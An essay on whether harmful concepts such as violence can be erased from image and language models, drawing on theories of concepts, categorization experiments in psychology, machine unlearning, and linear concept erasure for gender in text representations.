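# Can a Harmful Concept Be Erased If It Has No Defining Attributes?

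## The question, and four accounts of what a concept is

Concept erasure means changing a neural network, its internal activity, or how it generates output so that the network no longer expresses or reveals a chosen concept. Developers want it because networks learn from enormous, mostly unsorted collections of text and images, and can then reproduce things the developers did not intend, such as nude pictures, a living artist's style, the text of a novel, or knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen. Retraining from scratch on cleaner data is expensive, so most work focuses on removing the concept from a network that has already learned it.

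Suppose the makers of an image generator, a program that turns a written description into a picture, decide to erase "violence," the target concept. They would presumably have to remove blood. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, point out that violence also includes gunfights and riots, and they show two existing erasure methods that mostly catch the bloodshed and miss the rest. Even with gunfights and riots added to the list, someone has to decide whether to keep pictures of boxing matches, which have punches and sometimes blood, and operating rooms, which have more blood than most gunfights. If they are kept, they count as neighbor concepts, meaning concepts close to the target in meaning or appearance that the erasure is supposed to leave alone.

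Researchers have mostly left this question open. In their survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) describe a concept as a "semantically meaningful and generative unit," and their examples include the Eiffel Tower, the style of *Starry Night*, freedom, nudity and violence. These may not all be the same sort of thing, since the Eiffel Tower is a single object and the others are not. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) raises the question of whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's, and finds that it is often unclear what even an ideal method should do. Its experiments cover ten objects and three art styles, and leave abstract ideas such as violence to future work.

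A pessimist could turn the difficulty into an argument:

1. To erase a concept, a developer must specify the target.
2. A full specification is a list of attributes, each necessary for falling under the concept and together sufficient for it.
3. Many harmful concepts, violence among them, have no such list.
4. So nobody can erase those concepts.

The argument shifts slightly from a specification in line 1 to a *full* specification in line 2, and its conclusion follows only if erasure needs a full one. Whether it does depends partly on what concepts are, which philosophers and psychologists have long argued about, and partly on how networks store what they learn.

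### Four accounts

The oldest answer is the classical account, on which a concept is a definition, meaning a set of attributes that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* traces this view back to Socrates, who wanted to know what all pious acts share and rejected a list of pious acts as an answer. In the standard example, a bachelor has to be adult, male and unmarried, and anything that is all three is a bachelor. One tests a proposed definition by looking for counterexamples. "Four-sided closed plane figure" is too broad for "square" because it includes trapezoids, and "red four-sided regular figure" is too narrow because it excludes blue squares.

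The classical account is appealing because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains, the same few parts account for how people learn a concept, how they sort things with it and what it refers to. If violence had such parts, a developer could list them and remove each one. Line 2 of the argument applies the classical account to this engineering task.

The account has a poor record, though. After about 2,500 years of trying, philosophers agree on definitions for "bachelor," "sister" and some concepts in logic and mathematics, but for hardly any others they cared about. "Knowledge" looked like justified true belief until Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and dozens of papers later philosophers still haven't agreed on a replacement. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, collect six objections to the account. One is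 that concepts can have blurred boundaries. Another is what psychologists call typicality, the finding that people rate some members of a category as better examples of it than others, which a definition gives no reason to expect.

Defenders can reply that borderline black cats don't show that "black cat" lacks a definition, since a definition can be exactly as vague as the words in it. Similarly, "deliberate physical harm to a person" could define violence even though it is vague, because it is perhaps no vaguer than violence itself. The bigger problem with this definition is that it excludes a rioter who smashes an empty shop's window, since the rioter harms nobody.

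On the prototype account, no attribute has to be shared by every member of a category. Membership depends on similarity to a summary of what members tend to be like. In Laurence and Margolis's example, the summary for birds might include flying, singing, nesting in trees and laying eggs, with some attributes weighing more than others. A robin has all of these attributes, and an ostrich has enough of them to count as a bird. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* contrasts this with the exemplar account, in which people remember individual members rather than a summary, and put a new item into the category whose remembered members it most resembles.

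The two accounts lead to much the same classifications for compact categories, but they should differ for scattered ones. The average of a knife fight and a bombed street may not look like either, so a single summary is a poor guide to what belongs in the category, while comparison with a set of remembered cases still works well.

The idea of family resemblance comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 66, he asks what all games have in common and tells the reader to look instead of assuming that there must be something. Board games share many features with card games, but some features disappear and others appear. He asks whether all games are amusing and whether they all have winners and losers. Patience has only one player, and a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it isn't winning or losing. Skill and luck matter in some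 games, but skill at chess differs from skill at tennis. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but lacks almost all the other features. In section 67, Wittgenstein calls these overlapping similarities "family resemblances" because build, eye color, gait and temperament overlap in the same way among members of a family. He also uses the image of a thread, which is strong because many fibers overlap, not because one fiber runs the whole length.

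Prototype theorists have claimed Wittgenstein as an ancestor, with some justice, but family resemblance is a more modest idea. It describes how the members of a category are related, without claiming that people store a summary of the category or instances of it. Hommen (2025), in *Family resemblance and the problem of universals*, notes that Wittgenstein also accepted strictly defined concepts, such as cardinal number, and argues that his main target was the idea that people need to know a definition before they can understand and use a word. Most people who can recognize a violent picture, for example, have never had a definition of violence.

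On theory-based accounts, a concept gets its content from its place in a person's beliefs about a whole domain, which is why even children say that a dog remains a dog after surgery to make it look like a raccoon. Atomists hold that the concepts behind single words have no internal structure and get their content from their relation to things in the world. Eliminativists think prototypes, theories and the rest have so little in common that psychology should stop talking about concepts.

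### Four members with nothing in common

A toy example makes the difficulty for erasure concrete. Take four items and write the attributes of each as letters: ABC, BCD, CDA and DAB. These are the members of the category. Two outsiders, AEF and DGH, do not belong. (The philosopher Renford Bambrough used a five-letter version to explain family resemblance.)

No letter appears in all four members, so deleting any single letter leaves one member intact. Deleting A everywhere, for example, leaves BCD whole but removes a third of the outsider AEF. Deleting all four letters from A to D removes every member completely, but it also damages the outsiders, reducing them to EF and GH.

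An intermediate option is to delete only B and C. Every member has at least one of these letters, so every member loses something, and what remains is A, D, DA and DA. Neither outsider has a B or a C, so neither changes. This looks like a clean erasure of a category with no common attribute, but it depends on which outsiders are present. If we add BIJ and CKL, every letter that could be cut also belongs to some outsider. The collateral damage here depends on how much the outsiders share with the members, and even an attribute common to all members wouldn't have helped if the outsiders had it too.

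The category can still be defined as "has at least three of A to D." All four members meet this condition and both outsiders fail it, so it is necessary and sufficient. A category can therefore have a definition even if its members share no common attribute. Pointing out that violent scenes have no single thing in common is not enough to support line 3 of the argument.

Wittgenstein considered a similar objection, that the members share the disjunction of all their common properties, and answered that this is "only playing with words." He added that one might as well say that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of the fibers. His answer seems fair against a plain disjunction. "Has A or B or C or D" is true of all four members, but it is also true of both outsiders, so it doesn't separate members from outsiders. His answer is much weaker against the at-least-three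 rule, because that rule sorts every item correctly.

The better answer is in section 68, where Wittgenstein says that no boundary closes off the use of a word like "game". A rule of the form "at least three of these" needs a complete list of attributes. In the chain ABCD, BCDE, CDEF, DEFG, EFGH, each item shares three letters with the next, the first and last share none, and the chain can always be extended with a new letter, as in FGHI. Violence looks more like the chain than like the closed set of four, because people keep finding new ways to hurt each other and extending the word to cover them.

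The letters also obscure a problem because they are given in advance. Poker and stock trading both involve real money, but that does not make stock trading a game. Hommen discusses this as the problem of "wide-open texture". Resemblances are everywhere, and the idea of overlapping similarities doesn't determine which ones count. An engineer hoping to cut the shared attributes of violence would first have to find out which ones those are.

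Still, section 69 adds that people can draw a boundary for a special purpose, and erasure is such a purpose. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) make a similar point about language models in *Position*. A developer asked to make a model forget harmful behavior must decide, as a matter of policy, whether to block only step-by-step weapon instructions or broadly relevant chemistry too. In practice, the line often depends on a detector, a classifier that determines whether an output contains the target concept. In their tests on broad concepts, Cai and colleagues count the images that detectors flag as inappropriate. A developer who works this way can get a sharp target, but it may not match what people mean by violence.

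### Definition, extension and representation

A concept's definition, extension and representation are easy to confuse. The definition, if it has one, gives the conditions something must meet to fall under the concept. The extension is the set of things the concept applies to. The representation is whatever inside a mind or a network recognizes or produces those things.

Concepts with different definitions can have the same extension. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "triangular figure" and "trilateral figure", which necessarily apply to the same shapes but seem to differ in meaning, since one is about angles and the other about sides. Someone can therefore specify an extension without choosing a definition, either with a long enough list or by appointing a judge whose verdict everyone agrees to accept.

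The philosopher Georges Rey distinguished what it is to look like a bird from what it is to be one. A person might sort birds perfectly well by typical features even if being a bird consists in something else. A network's internal representation of a concept can differ from both. A network could draw good squares with nothing inside it that corresponds to "four-sided," and it could have one simple internal feature that represents violence even though violence has no definition. None of the four accounts settles how a network represents a concept, since the psychological ones are theories about people.

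This matters for the pessimist's argument because its lines are about different things. Line 2 requires a definition, but the developer acts on a representation and checks the result against an extension, by seeing whether the model still produces violent pictures. To conclude that a concept can't be erased because it has no definition, the pessimist needs a further reason to think that such a concept must also lack a usable representation or a usable extension. Whether it does depends partly on how particular networks behave.

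### What developers can change

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called activations, with one number for each unit in the layer. One can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the idea that features of the input correspond to directions in this space, and that the further the point lies along a direction, the more strongly the feature is present, or the more evidence the input provides for it. If violence corresponded to a direction, a developer could subtract every point's component along that direction without defining violence.

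That condition is far from certain. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits the popular form of the idea to Elhage and colleagues in 2022, and says that defining a "feature" is not at all trivial. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes from the evidence on language models that the strong version, in which every feature has its own clean direction, is "almost certainly false." It grants that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well enough to be useful.

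Most of the image generators at issue are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to pictures step by step, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise it predicts until an image appears. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of these models, does this on a compressed version of the image to reduce computation. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the user's prompt into vectors, and a mechanism called cross-attention lets each region of the picture draw on the words relevant to it.

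The prompt gets its force from guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once without the prompt and once with it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε(z) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here z is the noisy image so far, c is the prompt, ε is the network's noise prediction and α sets the strength. With α at 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Cai and colleagues mostly use 7.5, which pushes the image well past that prediction. Negative guidance does the reverse. It takes a description p of something unwanted and subtracts β · [ε(z, p) − ε(z)], so each step moves away from p. It leaves the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged.

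Fine-tuning changes a network's weights by training it a little further on chosen material. *SELECT* (2025) gives a general formula for a common family of erasure methods that change the network. The first part of the formula rewards the edited network for treating the target's name as the original network treated some harmless anchor concept, so that "street fight" might produce "people in a street." The second part penalizes changes in how the network handles other concepts, and a coefficient sets the strength of that penalty. The formula identifies the target by name rather than by attributes, so erasure depends on what the network already associates with that name. Xie and colleagues add that erasure methods typically assume a concept is at least partly separate from others inside the network, an assumption that may not hold for violence.

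Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Much of the early work dealt with people's legal right to have their data deleted. The developer divides the training data into a forget set, which represents what the model must lose, and a retain set, which represents what it must keep. The usual standard of success is that the altered model should be statistically indistinguishable from one trained on the retain set alone.

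A model can meet this standard and still retain the concept behind the removed examples. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a model to forget two circles and a star from a collection of shapes. A model trained without those three still gets the circles right, because it learned about circles from all the others, but it gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. Removing the influence of given examples is therefore a different goal from removing the concept behind them. The paper reserves the word "unlearning" for removing the concept, and measures success against a model trained on no instance of it. Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve the word for removing precisely specified data.

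The stricter standard brings the definition problem back in another form. Someone has to find every instance of the concept in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be possible in practice, and that a partial forget set does not uniquely specify a concept. Two circles and a star, for example, could represent circles and stars or shapes in general. A developer who supplies a forget set is like Wittgenstein's speaker, who explains "game" by describing a few games and adding that these "and similar things" are games. People usually extend such examples as intended, but an algorithm might not. Still, the standard requires the concept's extension, meaning all of its instances, so a reliable way of sorting the data would meet it without a definition.

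Researchers usually test methods called concept erasure differently, by looking at the outputs or checking whether some class of classifier can still find the concept in the activations. Passing may show only that the concept no longer appears under ordinary use (suppression), not that the model can no longer produce it (removal).

### What erasure would have to be

If a network's representation of violence followed the classical account, deleting any one defining attribute would erase the concept, since each is necessary. Without the attribute "unmarried", for example, nothing would qualify as a bachelor. Typical and unusual instances should disappear together. The deletion could also affect other concepts that share the attribute, as removing "unmarried" would alter the concept of an unmarried woman.

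On the prototype account the thing to delete is a central tendency. The most typical instances should go first, and odd ones should tend to survive. The missed gunfights and riots fit that pattern. They also fit Cai and colleagues' own explanation, which is that a broad concept occupies several separate regions inside the model, so that a method aiming at one of them misses the others. (They call the centers of these regions "prototypes," several to a concept, which is looser than the psychologists' usage.)

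Under the exemplar account, a developer would have to delete nearly all of a concept's stored instances. In the letter example, if only ABC were deleted, each of the three remaining members would share two letters with it, so ABC would still be recognizable. A small forget set should therefore achieve little unless the method generalizes beyond it.

If a concept's members are linked only by family resemblance, erasing it means removing several overlapping attributes, because no single attribute is common to every member. Removing enough of them to cover every member may also damage the concept's neighbors, and the extent of the damage depends on which attributes they share with the target, as it did with B and C. If the concept can still gain members, removing attributes that cover all the current ones may miss the next one.

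## How people store and forget categories, and whether language models do the same

The predictions about what deletion would do to a concept come mostly from theories about people, which psychologists have been testing for about fifty years. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) tested Wittgenstein's idea that overlapping similarities hold a category together. Nobody had checked this for ordinary categories, so the study looked at furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing.

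They took 20 items from each category, ranging from the best examples to very poor ones, using ratings Rosch had collected earlier. The weapons range from guns, knives and swords to words, feet and screwdrivers. Each of 400 psychology students got six items, one per category, and had ninety seconds per item to list its attributes, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then struck out attributes that were clearly false. They also credited an item with any attribute on the category's list that was clearly true of it, even if no student had listed it for that item.

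An attribute's weight is the number of items in the category that have it, from 1 to 20, and an item's family-resemblance score is the sum of its attributes' weights. For example, in the chain ABCD, BCDE, CDEF, DEFG, EFGH, the letters D and E occur in four items each, C and F in three, B and G in two, and A and H in one. CDEF is the best example, with a score of 3 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 14, even though no letter occurs in all five items. The items on either side of it score 13, and the two at the ends score 10.

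The students' lists showed much the same pattern. In four of the six categories, only one attribute was true of all 20 items, and in the other two, none was. Even that one attribute, such as "you eat it" for fruit, often didn't distinguish members from nonmembers. The scores still tracked typicality closely, with rank correlations (1 if the orderings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated) from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

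The best examples of a category have a lot in common. The five most typical vehicles share 36 attributes, and the five least typical share two. For weapons, the figures are nine and zero. Rosch and Mervis think people insist that the members of a category must have many things in common, even when they can't name one without a counterexample, because they are thinking of the best examples. A developer who listed the attributes of violence from the first few scenes that came to mind would probably make the same mistake.

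Another 400 students wrote down three categories for each item. The more typical an item was, the more its own category dominated the answers, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.83. A poor example of a weapon, such as a screwdriver, can be a good example of a tool. This is a problem for erasure, because the members that are easiest to miss are also the ones most closely tied to concepts worth keeping.

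The method is somewhat biased against finding definitions. Ninety seconds may be too short to work out what makes something furniture, though it is long enough to write "has legs", and Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher can always invent defining attributes. The result also depends on how broad the category is. When they used pictures of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, 15 of each, many more attributes were common to every picture in a category. The scores still correlated with typicality, from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. So "cat" may be easier to erase than "violence" because it is a narrower category, regardless of the network.

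An item can be a poor example of a category and still belong to it, as a penguin does to birds. To study membership rather than typicality, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had thirty students judge 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in each of two sessions. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On items of middling typicality, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers. According to a book passage quoted in *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, they changed 22% of their answers for items in the middle and under 3% for the best examples and the clear nonmembers, so they weren't simply careless.

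If people sort the same item differently on two occasions, it is unclear which items the concept covers, however it is defined. Some of the apparent error of any erasure method will then be noise in the labels.

Can similarity alone explain both kinds of judgment? Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, went back to the same data to find out. On his version of the prototype account, a person adds up the weights of the prototype's attributes that an item has, and accepts the item if the total passes a threshold:

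Σ w(k) over the attributes k that the item has > t

Typicality ratings should reflect the total, and yes-or-no answers should reflect whether the total passes the threshold t, so an item rated more typical than another should never be less likely to count as a member. This mostly held, except for unfamiliar items, items that people associate with a category for other reasons, and items whose appearance and underlying nature suggest different answers.

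Appearance affects how people categorize things more than theory-based accounts predict. Hampton describes an earlier experiment about an animal that was born to two zebras but looked and behaved like a horse because of a special diet. Only a third of people said it was really a zebra.

### Odd numbers have good examples too

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated Rosch's experiments with concepts that supposedly have definitions: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, as they did with fruit, and were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to the category. Educated adults also call 400 a better even number than 798. In a third experiment, the researchers asked new participants whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. The participants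 judged "odd number" to be well defined, but still gave graded ratings.

So graded ratings can't show that a category lacks a definition. Violence could have one even if some scenes are better examples of it than others.

The objection defeats that inference, but not all of the other evidence. Besides grading the weapons, Rosch and Mervis's students failed to produce attributes that all weapons share and other things lack, whereas students given 3, 7 and 501 would presumably have written "not divisible by two" fairly soon. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed their minds about whether something belonged to a category at all. People also make mistakes with defined concepts, and are more likely to accept an equilateral triangle as a triangle than a scalene one. But we can use the definition to correct someone who rejects the scalene triangle, and it's hard to see how we could correct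 someone who rejects the bookends. Even this shows only that the category has a blurred boundary, which would also be true if it had a vague definition. "Black cat", for example, can be defined but still has borderline cases.

Armstrong and her coauthors outline a dual theory in which a concept has a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for identifying members. Hampton's example is "grandmother". A typical grandmother has white hair, a rocking chair and homemade cookies, but a woman only has to be the mother of a parent to be one. He accepts that prototype theory doesn't cover concepts like this, but still thinks it covers most everyday concepts.

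The dual theory suggests that erasure might fail by removing only a concept's typical features. An edit might remove the white hair, the rocking chair and the cookies, but leave the model still able to work out who somebody's grandmother is.

### The similarity rules

None of this settles whether people store a summary or instances, since either could produce the same ratings. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that judgments come entirely from remembered instances. In their theory, a new item retrieves stored items and their category labels in proportion to how similar the stored items are to it.

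Their notation gives each item a 1 or a 0 on each of several dimensions, such as color, shape, size and number. Two items get a factor of 1 for each dimension on which they match and a factor between 0 and 1 for each on which they differ, and their similarity is the product of the factors. If every mismatch has the same factor s, then two items that differ on m dimensions have similarity s^m. The probability of putting a new item x into category A rather than B is

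P(A) = Σ sim(x, a) / [Σ sim(x, a) + Σ sim(x, b)]

where the sums run over all the stored members a of A and b of B.

Psychologists have written the prototype rule in several ways. The simplest one to compare uses the same formula but replaces each category's instances with their average, so each sum has only one term.

Medin and Schaffer's own example has two members of A, 1110 and 1010, two members of B, 0001 and 1100, and a new item, 1101. With s set to 0.2, the similarities are:

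| Stored item | Category | Mismatches with 1101 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | A | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1010 | A | 3 | 0.008 |
| 0001 | B | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1100 | B | 1 | 0.2 |

The total similarity is 0.048 for A and 0.24 for B, so the new item goes into B with probability 0.24 / 0.288, or 83%. The prototype rule compares the new item with each category's average, which is (1, ½, 1, 0) for A and (½, ½, 0, ½) for B. The new item is 2.5 mismatches from A's average and 1.5 from B's. The similarities are therefore 0.2^2.5 ≈ 0.018 and 0.2^1.5 ≈ 0.089, and the probability of B is again 83%.

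The two rules agree exactly here, which helps explain why the dispute has lasted so long. Categories with the same average but different members can separate them. Suppose category X contains 0111 and 1000, category Y contains 0011 and 1100, and the new item is 1111. Both categories average out to (½, ½, ½, ½), so the prototype rule gives each a 50% chance. On the exemplar rule, X gets s + s³ = 0.208, because one of its members differs from the new item in one feature and the other differs in three. Y gets 2s² = 0.08, because both of its members differ in two. The new item therefore goes into X 72% of the time. Medin and Schaffer built their tests on this sort of contrast, and in four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, their exemplar theory consistently fitted people's choices better than its rivals did.

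Multiplying the factors also means that one attribute can act as if it were necessary, even though memory contains no definition. A mannequin resembles a person in many respects, but nobody counts it as one. If the factor for a mismatch in being alive is close to zero, the whole product is close to zero, however well the other attributes match.

Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, works with a generalized version that handles continuous dimensions. Items are points in a space, and similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

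d(x, y) = [Σ |x(m) − y(m)|^r]^(1/r)

sim(x, y) = e^(−d(x, y))

When r = 1, distances add up across dimensions, and the exponential turns the sum back into Medin and Schaffer's product. When r = 2, the distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which Nosofsky uses for dimensions that people can't easily separate. He also weights each stored item by how often the person saw it.

Nosofsky applied this to an older experiment in which people learned to assign descriptions of individuals to two clubs. Each description had three traits, coded by number. Mostly 1s meant Club 1 and mostly 2s meant Club 2. People classified the pure cases, 111 and 222, most confidently, even though they had never seen them in training. But they most confidently recognized items they had seen often, such as 112. Other psychologists had taken this difference as a sign that people store an abstraction alongside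 the instances.

But a model that stored only instances and had one adjustable number reproduced both patterns. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the classification ratings and 0.94 with the recognition ratings. A category's best example evidently doesn't have to be stored, since the model gave 111, which was not stored, an 86.5% chance of going into Club 1, compared with 78% for the stored item 112.

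*Exemplar Theory's Predicted Typicality Gradient Can Be Tested and Disconfirmed* reports that prototype theories fit people's judgments in an influential task with distorted dot patterns, but the gradient predicted by exemplar theory doesn't, even when the exemplar model is given extra flexibility.

Some models fall between storing one prototype per category and storing every instance. The psychologist John Anderson's model allows several prototypes per category, one for each cluster of instances. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that this model includes Medin and Schaffer's as a special case, in which each cluster contains a single instance. With only one cluster per category, it is an ordinary prototype model. SUSTAIN, a learning model described in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025), usually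 settles on a few clusters per category.

People may move along this range as they learn. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) models a 560-trial experiment in which learners at first misclassified the exceptions to a category and later got them right. Its program, Cobweb, shows the same shift. It arranges what it learns in a tree, with single instances at the tips and prototypes further in. In models like these, the choice between prototypes and exemplars becomes a question of how many clusters there are. That may be the more useful question for a developer, because the number of clusters is roughly the number of places an edit would have to reach. Cai and colleagues' several regions for violence would fall somewhere in the middle of the range.

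### Forgetting the instances first

Medin and Schaffer also review what happens when people are tested on a category several days after learning it. People forget the items they trained on faster than the prototype, which they never saw. The obvious explanation is that people remember both the instances and a summary of them, and that the summary lasts longer.

Hintzman and Ludlam (1980), in *Differential forgetting of prototypes and old instances*, simulated a memory that stores only instances. As with people, its performance declined faster on old instances than on the prototype, so a separately stored prototype isn't needed to explain the difference.

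The context model's formula reproduces the effect in a small example. Suppose category A has the members 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, and category B has 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. The prototype of A is 1111, which isn't stored. Forgetting can be treated as a rise in s, which makes differences between items count for less. Deleting a stored instance is a different kind of loss, closer to what a developer does with a forget set. The table gives the probability that the model puts each item into A.

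| State of memory | 0111 (trained) | 1111 (never seen) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp (s = 0.1) | 97% | 99% |
| Blurred (s = 0.5) | 68% | 80% |
| Sharp, with 0111 deleted | 50% | 99% |
| Sharp, with only 1110 left in A | 25% | 96% |

Blurring
 lowers the result for the trained item by 29 points and for the prototype by 19. The trained item depends heavily on the exact match with its own record, because it is two mismatches away from every other member of A and from three of the four members of B. Blurring makes mismatches count for less, so that record stands out less. The prototype doesn't depend on any single record, because it is one mismatch away from everything in A and three from everything in B.

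Deleting the record of 0111 reduces the model's accuracy on that item to chance but leaves its accuracy on the prototype unchanged. After losing three of the four instances, the model still puts the prototype in the right category 96% of the time. The model recognizes the prototype without storing it, so a developer would have no prototype record to delete.

The same loss of memory looks trivial on a test that forces a choice between A and B, where the figure is 96%, but severe on a test of whether 1111 seems familiar at all. Familiarity depends on the summed similarity of 1111 to everything in memory, which falls by about three quarters, from 0.404 to 0.104.

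Real data show a similar pattern for familiarity. Nosofsky reanalyzed an experiment by Omohundro in which people learned categories of dot patterns and returned a week later. They were shown three patterns and had to pick the one they had seen. One of the wrong patterns was closer to the category's prototype than the correct one, and the other was further away. For categories with four members, people chose correctly 58% of the time and chose the pattern nearer the prototype 28% of the time. With twelve members, the figures were 43% and 39%. The instance-only model came close to all of these numbers. The more instances a category has, the harder it becomes to tell a real memory from a plausible new member. The same difficulty may arise when a language model that has supposedly forgotten some examples still produces things very like them.

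### Typicality in language models

Language models learn categories from text, mostly by predicting missing or upcoming words. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested whether they also learn which members of a category are typical, using statements such as "a robin is a bird" and inferences about categories, and found only moderate effects. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that the probabilities models gave to items correlated with human typicality in nearly all the categories tested, though the strength of the correlation varied greatly between categories.

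Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked inside the models instead. They digitized ratings from two of Rosch's studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They then automatically grouped the vectors that more than 40 models assign to these items and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

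The models captured typicality much less well. For each item, Shani and colleagues measured how close its vector lies to the vector of the category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's typicality ratings. In the input layer, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models. Correlations were even lower in the layers that separated categories best. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure.

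That conclusion may go too far, because the word "bird" is not the prototype of birds. It appears in its own contexts, so its vector needn't lie near the average of the vectors for words like "robin" and "sparrow". A model could therefore have well-organized categories and still do badly on this measure. The experiment also needed access to the models' vectors, so it couldn't include the closed frontier models of the time.

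A more direct test would compare each item with the category's members. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) comes closer to that. Researchers sorted a language model's representations of everyday objects with a prototype rule, which uses one average per category, and with an exemplar rule, which uses the individual members. The prototype rule was right 90.87% of the time on one standard set of categories and 92.37% on another, compared with 87.46% and 88.63% for the exemplar rule. The researchers applied these rules from outside, so the results don't show that the model itself sorts things by either one. They do show that a single average per category can pick out its members fairly reliably in a model's representations, without anyone writing a definition. However, the categories were mostly concrete, and examples of violence might be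 much more scattered.

*LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tests typical attributes in twelve models of very different sizes, using 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and "fast". People know that a red airplane is still fast, that a strong engine makes an airplane more likely to be fast, and that a broken engine makes it less likely. The test measures how probable the feature is as the next word, relative to the model's most probable next word, and checks whether irrelevant, strengthening and weakening contexts affect this measure as they should.

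Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details. The smallest model passed that comparison 71.4% of the time, and two much larger ones passed it 95.5% of the time. But the share of strengthening contexts that strengthened the association fell from 81.9% to about 50%, which is chance. Mun and colleagues suspect that large models memorize the bare statement. They tested part of this by training a small model from scratch on stories about invented categories. Repeating a rule verbatim made the model's knowledge less flexible, while a mixture of examples, exceptions and contexts helped.

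Some of the decline could also come from the measure. For example, a good model might reasonably complete "Airplanes with strong engines are" with "expensive". But the measure is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because its scores had an overall correlation of 0.88 with another model's judgments of freely written answers.

Language models often give the same answer when asked for an example of a category. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree," giving each model each prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees they named. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. Word frequency doesn't explain this concentration well, since the models' favorite answer was the one with the highest word frequency in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato"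 is a more frequent word than "carrot", but it accounted for only 4 of the 828 vegetables named.

Naming an example of a category and rating how typical it is are different tasks, and a model that nearly always answers "oak" when asked to name a tree may still contain plenty of information about hornbeams. If an edit removed only oaks, a test that just asked for a tree could easily make it look as if the whole category had been erased.

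## Removing gender from text representations

Testing by asking for a tree covers only the question someone thought to ask. The strongest guarantee anyone has for concept erasure is a mathematical proof for gender in text, which covers a whole class of tests at once.

Developers want to remove gender because programs that judge people by their texts can detect it, not because it is harmful in the way violence is. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of a company that screens résumés and doesn't want a candidate's gender to affect who gets hired. Deleting "she" and "Ms." wouldn't be enough, since the name of a women's college gives the same information. Researchers therefore edit the vector that a language model computes from the text.

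The standard test uses Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies, each labeled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. BERT turns each biography into a vector of 768 numbers, and a simple classifier guesses the profession from the vector. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such a classifier correctly identified the professions of women and of men. The more women a profession had, the more the classifier favored women in it, with a correlation of 0.867, so a classifier like this tends to miss male nurses and female surgeons.

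An erasure method is given only labels for gender, not a definition, so the annotations determine where the boundary lies. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) point out in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that gender isn't binary, so two labels already simplify the concept.

### Linear guardedness

Let X be the vector and Z the label, with 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. A linear predictor multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, giving the score b + w·x. A constant predictor ignores the vector and gives everyone the same score.

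The vectors linearly guard the label if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the individual predictions' losses. The usual losses for training classifiers are convex.

Belrose and colleagues proved that this condition holds exactly when the average vector for women equals the average vector for men, so we can check it by comparing two averages instead of testing infinitely many linear predictors.

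Suppose first that the averages are equal, and take any linear predictor. Replacing each person's score with the average score for their gender can't raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Since the predictor is linear, the average score for women is the score of the women's average vector, and the same goes for men. Those two vectors are equal, so everyone now has the same score. So for any linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

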